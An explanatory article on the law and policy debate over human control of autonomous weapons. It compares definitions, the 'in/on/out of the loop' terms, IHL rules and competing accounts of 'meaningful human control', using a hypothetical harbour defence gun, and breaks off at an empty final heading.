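# Human control of autonomous weapons: the law, the policy debate, and the engineering standards for dividing authority between people and machines

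## What is an autonomous weapon, and who oversees it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. To "engage" a target means to apply force to it, such as by firing a gun or releasing a missile. The person who activates the weapon generally does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, because that depends on whether its sensors later detect something that matches a stored description of a target, called a "target profile".

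Weapons of this kind are already in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how force may be used in war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists mines, certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target), the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and the active protection systems that intercept projectiles fired at vehicles. Apart from mines, militaries typically use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening as armed forces invest in swarms, in artificial intelligence (AI) for targeting and in attacking a wider range of targets. Many states now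 say that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced by campaigners.

A weapon's appearance is not a reliable sign of whether it is autonomous. The Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its pilot, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. For example, a mine that explodes under a vehicle's weight needs only a pressure sensor.

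### The steps of an attack

Soldiers divide an attack on a fleeting target into steps. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a publisher's summary of US doctrine for defence against drones, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use the same steps in the last edition of their targeting doctrine released to the public. Diplomats and policy writers prefer a shorter list: find, identify, select, engage and assess. The two lists correspond reasonably well. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's (2022) targeting doctrine, places positive identification of a fleeting target in the "fix" step. Selection falls roughly under "target".

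In a hypothetical example of these steps, a gun with one operator guards a harbour against attack drones. It has a radar and a camera classifier (software that sorts images into categories such as "drone" or "bird"). Up to ten drones arrive together at 40 metres per second, and the system detects them 2 km away, which is 50 seconds before they arrive. An operator who handled ten drones one after another would have five seconds for each, including the time the gun takes to turn and fire.

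The attack begins when the radar finds a moving object and starts to track it. The camera turns towards the object and the classifier identifies it as a drone. A person or a machine then selects the drone, which means deciding to attack that particular one. The gun engages it by aiming and firing. The final step is to assess whether the drone has fallen, whether a second burst is necessary and whether anything else was hit.

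A machine can perform all of these steps, and on most modern air-defence weapons it already performs several. The argument over autonomous weapons is mainly about two of them, selection and engagement. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy directive on these weapons, includes identification in target selection, which it defines as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Separating the two is useful because they go wrong in different ways. If the classifier labels a gull as a drone, the identification has failed, but if the gun fires at a correctly labelled drone while a ferry is passing underneath, the error is in selection.

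### Three categories of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of a common meaning in the American debate too. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. The directive still has the most exact published vocabulary, and it classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is.

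A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides what to attack, the Department of Defense allows the machine to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition on its final approach.

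Whether a weapon is working autonomously or semi-autonomously depends largely on the phrase "specific group", which covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. If the harbour operator sees ten drones and approves an attack on those ten with one command, the gun is working semi-autonomously. If the operator tells the gun to fire at any drone of a certain model that turns up, the gun is working autonomously, because nobody has selected the drones it will hit.

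An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets on its own. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which don't wait for approval but let an operator watch and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Congressional Research Service pairs categories of weapon autonomy with three popular expressions: human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

| Category | Who or what selects the target | The operator's part during an engagement | Loop term | The harbour gun in this mode |
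|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Chooses each target or specific group | In the loop | The operator marks drones on a screen, and the gun fires only at those |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Machine | Watches, and can stop the engagement in time | On the loop | The gun fires at whatever matches its target profile, and the operator has a stop control |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Machine | None | Out of the loop | The gun fires in the same way with nobody at the console |

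One weapon can appear in more than one row. The harbour gun could fit all three in one night if its designers had given it the necessary modes, so it is often impossible to say whether a weapon is autonomous without specifying its mode.

### Why the loop terms mislead

The loop terms describe a person's role at the moment of firing and leave out what people decided beforehand. Suppose that at dusk the harbour operator switches the gun to automatic fire, having set the sector it covers, the kind of object it may attack and the hour at which it must stop. Drones arrive at three in the morning and the gun destroys them. If the operator was watching, the usual label is "on the loop". If the operator had left the console, the label becomes "out of the loop", although the same human choices, made hours earlier, governed the gun in both cases. The ICRC likewise insists that a person always decides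 to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, however much the machine does afterwards.

The *Rolling text* (2025) comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva. Its draft characterisation treats a weapon as autonomous even when an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so choosing those settings in advance does not put the operator back "in the loop".

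Sources disagree about how much the earlier choices should count. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by contrast, argues that human input at earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use. Both sides accept that the operator made real decisions at dusk, but they disagree about whether those decisions can replace one at three in the morning, when the facts may have changed.

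The terms can also suggest that people have more control over one weapon than another when the reverse is true. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on a target that a person has chosen, so it counts as semi-autonomous and its user as "in the loop", even if nobody can call it back after launch. The supervised harbour gun sounds less controlled, but its operator can stop it in mid-engagement. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the Department of Defense still classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The category then depends partly on how people use the weapon, so it can't be determined by inspecting the hardware alone.

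Official use of "human in the loop" has also varied. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes current "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates others in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Asked about the change, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was giving a general assurance about the whole department, using a phrase that the doctrine applies to one way of operating a system.

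### The three rules on attacks

Whatever the label, IHL applies to each strike. Three of its rules matter most.

Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only against the former. The harbour gun may therefore fire at an enemy attack drone, but not at a port authority's survey drone of about the same size and speed.

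The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Shooting down one unarmed reconnaissance drone above a crowded ferry could break this rule, even though the drone is a lawful target.

Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target and cancelling the attack if it proves unlawful. At the harbour, this would mean checking the boat traffic beneath the gun's field of fire before switching to automatic, and keeping a way to stop the gun if a boat enters that field.

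All three rules depend on circumstances, which can change between activation and firing. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. On this view, the user would have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

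That forecast is easier for some targets than for others. A military submarine is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and families fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape. The forecast also gets harder as the area and the time it covers grow. Predicting what will fly over one closed stretch of water during the next hour is manageable, but doing so for an open port over a week is close to guesswork. These differences are the legal reason for giving a weapon an operating envelope, meaning limits on the place, time, target type and number of engagements within which it may act.

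### Four kinds of requirement

The harbour gun may be required to cease fire within a set time after the operator presses the stop control. That requirement could come from a treaty, a ministry's directive, a safety standard or the navy's purchase contract. The wording might be identical in all four, but these sources differ in whom they bind, who can waive them and what happens after a breach.

Treaties and statutes are law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, customary international law binds states more widely, and a statute binds people and agencies within one country. The US Congress has legislated about the directive on autonomous weapons, but the provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists concern reporting. For instance, the Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. A bill binds nobody unless it is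 enacted. Axios, in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), reported one that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence.

The American directive is government policy, which binds the officials and forces under the government that issues it. But the executive can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive its special senior review in cases of urgent military need. NDTV reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

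A technical standard sets out how engineers should do something, such as analyse hazards or test software. It is binding only when a law, policy or contract makes it so. For example, the Department of Defense tells developers of autonomous weapons to follow Military Standard 882E on system safety.

A contract term binds only the buyer and the supplier, but policy can require that contracts include certain terms. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance on AI coding services that has been in force since September 2026. Under it, approved suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data to train models outside the department. An arms buyer could similarly require a stop control in one purchase contract and drop the requirement from the next.

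### Graded authority

A range of designs falls between a gun that waits for approval of every shot and one that fires unattended. In a design with graded authority, a machine may take different actions at different levels of independence, with conditions on each, and a human can widen or withdraw those permissions. The term covers several design traditions that developed separately, including the scales of automation in human-factors research, the selectable modes of air-defence weapons, and aircraft software in which a simple monitor can override a complex controller. It is a descriptive term, not an official category, and it does not appear in the American directive's glossary.

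A version of the harbour gun with graded autonomy might detect, track, classify and aim without the operator's approval, but fire only at drones the operator has selected. When a large group approaches, the operator could let the gun select drones itself, only over open water and for a few minutes, and could withdraw that permission at any moment. The gun would be semi-autonomous for most of the day and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon for those few minutes. The Department of Defense treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for approval purposes.

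## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding of a use of force, influence over it and responsibility for it that it counts as their own act. Since 2013, campaigners, think tanks and philosophers have proposed different answers to how much is enough. They disagree, for example, on whether an operator must be able to call off an attack that has already started.

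### From a campaign paper to the UN

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons and shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised British policy. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system assessed the rules of war properly. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. If that alone counts as human control, the minister's promise rules out almost nothing.

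The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects, the mission's aims and why a particular object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

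The same year, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns used similar wording when he told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November the campaigners took the phrase to Geneva in a memo to delegates of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) record in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that the phrase was a major theme of those states' first talks on the subject, in May 2014.

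*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks" as the phrase spread. The shorter phrase could be read in at least three ways: control over the weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. Good design and an off switch might give people control over a weapon system, but control over individual attacks requires somebody to consider each one.

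Some campaigners also began to use the phrase as a definition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The scope of a ban on weapons defined this way would depend on what "meaningful" means. Article 36 (2016) presented the phrase more modestly, as a way to structure the debate. It based the phrase on two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't in control either.

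### What the main accounts ask of an operator

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, built their account from existing practice. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries have supervised defences that engage incoming missiles or rockets without a button press for each one. Horowitz and Scharre took it that people do control these weapons, and looked for what the cases have in common. They arrived at three components:

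- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, well enough to make control effective.

The operator of the harbour gun would therefore have to know what the classifier tends to mistake for a drone, know what boats are on the water, and have a reason for switching to automatic fire. The operator would not have to approve each shot. CNAS (2015) told delegates in Geneva that these points help explain how people control non-autonomous weapons, and took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

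Starting from accepted weapons is realistic, but it assumes that human control over those weapons is already meaningful. In its 2013 memo to delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, the campaign group Article 36 called on states to explain in detail how they ensure control over the weapons they already own. If they can't, long use without controversy is weak evidence that the control was meaningful.

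Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), gives a much stricter account. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts research on human supervision of machines into five levels of human control and judges each one.

| Level | What the human does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
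| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the program provides | Acceptable if the human has time to deliberate and does so |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, because the program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects Level 3, even though most people would say that an operator who must approve every attack is "in the loop". He argues that when people think quickly and automatically, they accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may approve him as a target without looking around and seeing that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. A ranked list of targets creates the same danger at Level 2, because the operator may just take the one at the top.

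Sharkey also requires the person in charge to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. ICRAC had proposed very similar conditions in 2014, and Horowitz and Scharre objected that such control has rarely existed in war. Soldiers have attacked distant targets without full awareness of the area since the invention of the catapult, and they have long used weapons, such as thrown rocks, that they cannot stop after launch.

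The objection works well against the demand for full awareness but is less convincing against the demand for a way to stop the weapon. A rock lands roughly where the thrower aimed it, while an autonomous weapon may find a target its user never had in mind, so being able to call it back matters more.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, also members of Sharkey's committee, have tried to make his levels more flexible. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), they turned the levels into if-then rules that match a level of control to the circumstances of use. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they propose a high level of control by default, with exceptions that states would agree on. Defence against incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, since the supervised defences of some 30 countries would be unacceptable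 under Sharkey's verdicts alone.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC approached the question from the whole situation in which a weapon operates. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, conclude that the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in specific attacks. They group the means of achieving this under three headings:

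- Limits on the weapon cover the type of target, the area and duration of operation, the effects of the munition, and fail-safe mechanisms such as automatic shutdown.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for instance by an exclusion zone at sea or by barriers and warnings on land.
- Human-machine interaction covers supervision and the power to intervene.

Most uses would need all three, but they can partly make up for one another. Tighter limits on targets and on the surroundings have to compensate when missiles approach a ship too fast for a person to judge each one, or when an enemy jams the radio link through which an operator supervises a drone. But a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, which makes him unlawful to attack, so Boulanin and colleagues think that human supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary whenever a weapon is aimed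 at people.

They share Sharkey's suspicion of approval buttons. If an operator merely rubber-stamps a machine's choice, a nominally remote-controlled weapon may in effect be an autonomous one. They also cite a staffing rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles, N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them, and the added 1 is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. Supervising a swarm would require far more than one operator under this formula.

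### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. The paper derives two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Tracing" requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

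On this view, a person's presence at the moment of firing is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. If the harbour commander would never want the gun to fire over a ferry, the gun satisfies tracking in this respect when it holds fire whenever a ferry is there, even with nobody at the console. But an operator who approves every alert without understanding the classifier contributes little to tracing.

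The conditions give designers a goal, but it is hard to verify that a system meets them. Designers cannot show that a gun will respond to its commander's reasons in situations that nobody has foreseen or tested, and such situations may arise in a harbour.

### One person in control, or many?

Most of these accounts imagine an operator or a commander facing a decision. Merel Ekelhof, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, argues that control in modern armed forces is spread over the whole targeting process. Horowitz and Scharre's description of an air strike on a fixed target illustrates her point. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders exercise most of the human control, because they choose and authorise the target beforehand. The pilot flies the mission but does not select the target, and sensors and computers find the aim point.

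Others have reached similar conclusions. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, an Australian commentary, reports the Dutch view that people can exercise meaningful control in "the wider loop". Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, criticises the usual picture of full autonomy as disconnected from military planning.

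The objection to spreading control is that it can leave nobody in control of a particular attack. An engineer approves the harbour gun's target profile in January, a planner draws its sector in March, and an officer switches it on one evening in June. All three may do their jobs properly without knowing that the ferry company has added a late sailing. Horowitz and Scharre would hold each person accountable for his or her own part, but that doesn't ensure anyone has judged the attack as a whole. Article 36 accepts that information may come from many people and machines, but insists that it must come together at a point where somebody can make an informed judgement. Boulanin and colleagues likewise insist on control measures at the point of use.

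Ekelhof's argument is strongest for fixed targets, such as bunkers, because the planners know exactly what the bomb should hit. Planners who rely on an autonomous weapon do not know this, and what they do know goes out of date sooner.

### Judgment, context and command

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves out the word "control", which US officials find misleading and too restrictive, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). The US delegation in Geneva gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflex, and so exercises little judgment. Article 36 had used nearly the same example, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, to show why control must be meaningful.

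The United States and Article 36 agree that having a person press a button is not enough for human control, but they disagree about the remedy. The United States added that people can implement their judgment through automation, so they can exercise much of it during design and planning. Article 36 argues that people who rely on a program to make the legal judgment about a specific attack have abandoned their own role under the law.

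Until 2026, the Geneva drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both judgement and control and lets the amount vary with the circumstances. The SIPRI and ICRC study gives this some support. Its experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of measures was likely to suit them all. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. A general threshold would let a critic say that a weapon falls below it wherever it is used, while one that varies with context gives the state using the weapon more room to argue that its case is different.

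"Meaningful human command" is a more recent alternative. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses machines that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to watch. A commander would authorise the machines' behaviour beforehand in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

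To prepare a directive, commanders would train with the system and rehearse missions in simulation, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up so that people could follow each decision. They would consult experts on the likely outcomes, then set out what the machine may and may not do while out of contact. Devitt adds that a directive based on partial or misleading information would not make the commander morally responsible, just as a patient's directive is invalid if the patient was badly informed.

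Devitt acknowledges that researchers have largely failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions near the end of life change quickly. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few functions and will not change its mind. This makes the machine more predictable, but conditions on the battlefield can still change just as much. The analogy is also imperfect because a commander signs for a weapon that may harm others, whereas patients sign for their own bodies. Devitt responds that commanders still risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in a wrong.

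### One attack under eight standards

The wording of a definition can decide whether sensor-fuzed artillery shells, an example in Article 36's memo to delegates, count as being under meaningful human control. The shell's sensors search a set area for something like the heat of a vehicle engine, and the shell strikes the first object that matches, which could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander chooses the area but not what the shell hits within it.

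Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds three enemy armoured vehicles beside a farm road and then has to leave. Ten minutes later a trained artillery officer fires one well-tested shell at a search area 200 metres across. The officer knows that people live on the farm and has no newer picture of the road. None of the texts discusses this attack, so the conclusions below are inferences from their wording.

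| Standard | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Information, action and accountability | Doubtful | The officer acts deliberately and is accountable, but the information may be out of date |
| Informed decision, sufficient information, testing and training | Passes if the old picture is enough for a lawful decision | Nobody needs to be able to recall the shell |
| Full awareness, deliberation and a means to abort | Fails | Software makes the final choice and nobody can stop it |
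| Limits on weapon, environment and interaction | Fails as planned | The heat profile also fits farm vehicles, and nothing keeps them out |
| Tracking and tracing | Fails on tracking | The act leads back to the officer, but the sensor may not distinguish a tractor from a tank |
| Appropriate human judgment | Probably passes | The officer decided where, when and why to use the shell |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Unclear | An inhabited farm calls for more control than a desert, but the phrase doesn't settle how much |
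| Meaningful human command | Passes if the officer was fully informed | The officer set the limits beforehand and answers for the result |

If the drone had stayed and shown an empty road until the moment of firing, most of the doubts would be weaker. The shell would still fail Sharkey's test, because the officer could not stop it after firing.

### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that would seem to resolve the problem while meaning different things to different people. Devitt calls the parameters of "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous. If officers can't apply a rule before an attack, a court has little basis for judging them by it afterwards.

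Defenders can reply that IHL already relies on vague words, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality and "feasible" in the rule on precautions. Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point in a proportionality assessment lies, because finding it requires a moral judgment. In 2016 it added that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful" until states defined the control they meant.

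The comparison holds only in part. "Excessive" is vague about degree, but the proportionality rule specifies the two things an attacker must weigh, civilian harm and military advantage. Lawyers also have a standard for assessing the result, the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", which Devitt traces to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. "Meaningful human control" on its own does not specify what people must control, which people must control it, or when.

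Drafters could fix much of this. Restoring "over individual attacks" would specify what people must control, and the SIPRI and ICRC measures would partly define what that control requires. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes testing weapons against the standard by three factors: time, geography and discernment. The standard would still be vague about how much control is enough, but military manuals and courts could clarify that case by case, as they do for "feasible".

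The effect of a rule requiring human control over every attack would still depend on what counts as a single attack. Article 36 feared that greater autonomy would lead states to treat ever larger operations as single attacks. If a week of automatic fire at the harbour counted as one attack, one decision at the start of the week could satisfy the rule.

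## Does any law already require human control?

No treaty in force makes "meaningful human control" a general condition for using a weapon. The phrase does appear in a binding European Union rule, but that rule governs who may receive defence research money. Some lawyers think the lack of a treaty hardly matters, because the law of armed conflict already presupposes that a person makes the decisions. The United States, Russia and others reply that this law imposes duties on people but leaves them free to choose which machines to use.

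### What the rules on attacks presuppose

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the modern rules on attacks, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind it as customary law.

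The ICRC builds on this wording. It argues that states and armed groups are abstract, so the law can work only through people's decisions and actions. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for that attack. The harbour gun's classifier can match an object's size, speed and shape to those of an attack drone, but an officer has to decide whether that match is sufficient reason to open fire in this harbour tonight.

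Proportionality strengthens the argument. Software can estimate how many people a falling drone might kill on a ferry, but the estimate does not show whether that number is excessive, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. PACE (2022), a committee text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, concludes that such ethical judgements are "uniquely human" and that at least minimal human control is therefore indispensable.

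An officer can make part of the judgement in advance, though. An officer who sets the gun to hold fire whenever a vessel is underneath has decided that no single drone is worth the risk to a boat, and the gun applies that decision. This works only for hazards that the officer foresaw and the sensors can detect, so it does not protect swimmers whom the radar misses. The nature of proportionality therefore means that a person must do the weighing, but it does not determine how long before the shot they may do it.

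The ICRC asks for less than many campaigners do on the timing of human control. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It finds support for that starting point in the CCW's rules on mines, which attach several duties to the moment when soldiers lay a mine. On this reading, a week of automatic fire at the harbour could not count as one attack, and every engagement would have to be lawful in its own right. No one would have to approve each shot, but the law would limit what people may activate. They would have to forecast at activation whether each engagement would be lawful, which the ICRC considers difficult, if not impossible, when the targets are people.

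The law on weapons themselves leads to a similar limit, because customary law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC says this includes weapons whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain, and compares using them to blind firing. It adds that a system that keeps learning after activation, or a complex swarm whose behaviour can be described only in probabilities, would probably be unlawful too.

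This last step is open to challenge. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, since shells scatter around the aim point, and a well-tested classifier may have a known error rate even if no engineer can explain a particular output. The ICRC's concern is more persuasive where the error rate changes with the weather, the terrain or the enemy's attempts at deception, because the officer can then predict little from earlier tests.

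### Humanity, public conscience and the right to life

The Martens clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Its modern form, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, provides that people in cases not covered by a treaty remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018) that fully autonomous weapons fail the tests of humanity and public conscience. It argued that machines cannot feel compassion or respect the dignity of the people they kill, and that opinion polls, expert appeals and government statements show that the public conscience is against such weapons.

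Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, answered this kind of argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He reads the clause as a safeguard for gaps in treaty law and sees none here, because the ordinary rules on weapons and attacks already apply to autonomous weapons.

The best judicial guidance on the Martens Clause is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find that it made nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances. If the clause did not outlaw nuclear weapons outright, it is unlikely to prohibit a ship's gun that selects its own targets. It can still help lawyers choose between two plausible readings of a rule. The ICRC excludes the clause from its 2026 legal analysis.

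Human rights law is another possible source of a requirement for human control. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. PACE reasons that a state must define by law the limited circumstances in which it may use lethal force, and that autonomous weapons can conform to the convention only if clear rules govern them. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights. Its General Comment 36 (2018) says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they have established that using these weapons respects the right to life. The committee's comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty but do not bind states.

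Human rights law adds little to the law of armed conflict in wartime. The International Court of Justice held in the same 1996 opinion that whether a killing in hostilities is "arbitrary", and so a breach of the right to life, depends on the law of armed conflict. Human rights law adds more in policing, where officers may generally use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life, and a stored target profile is a poor basis for judging that necessity.

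Damien Cottier, the Swiss rapporteur of the Council of Europe committee, took the strongest position. His report calls for universal recognition that weapons which kill without any meaningful human control can never comply with humanitarian and human rights law, and that international law therefore already prohibits them. The call implies that states do not yet generally accept this. Human rights law also remains marginal in the treaty talks. Human Rights Watch was still asking for explicit references to it in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva in September.

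### The case against an implied requirement

Schmitt replies to the critics by distinguishing a weapon from its use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could direct it at a lawful target in the circumstances it was designed for. An autonomous weapon may pass this test in a desert or on the high seas even if using it in a city would be a crime. The test concerns what the force hits, so the absence of a person from the final engagement doesn't change it. Article 57 still applies to the people who decide to deploy the weapon.

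The precautions rule can even support using the automatic mode. If the harbour gun hit fewer civilian boats in that mode than it did under a tired operator, an officer's duty to minimise civilian harm would be a legal reason to switch it on. An implied rule that a person must approve each shot would then conflict with the purpose of the rules lawyers had derived it from.

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. The people using a weapon must make the legal judgements, so the weapon need not make them. The ICRC shares this premise. The Department infers from it that the law contains no rule about how a machine selects targets, provided that its user acts lawfully, while the ICRC infers that users cannot act lawfully unless they can foresee what the machine will select.

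Russia opposes a treaty but accepts that human control matters. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called it an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But he wanted states to decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state may decide what counts as control, other states have little basis for objecting that its control is inadequate.

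State practice also counts against the stricter versions of the implied requirement, since governments have not treated the supervised air defences of some 30 countries as a standing violation of IHL. Supporters of human control often write about it as law still to be made. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) describes the task as codifying a binding obligation, and Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss what a new CCW protocol should contain. "Codifying" can mean writing down an existing rule, so the word is not conclusive. In September 2026 the states in the Geneva group agreed by consensus on a text that includes control and human judgement, but it is not binding.

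Existing law, on the best-supported reading, requires a person to make an informed judgement before activating a weapon, and it rules out weapons too unpredictable for anyone to judge. It does not generally require a person to choose each target or to be able to stop every engagement. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack that proves unlawful, and PACE infers that users must be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects. However, armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall. An operator who has a stop control must use it when new facts show the attack to be unlawful, but it is much less certain that the law obliges designers to provide one.

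### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

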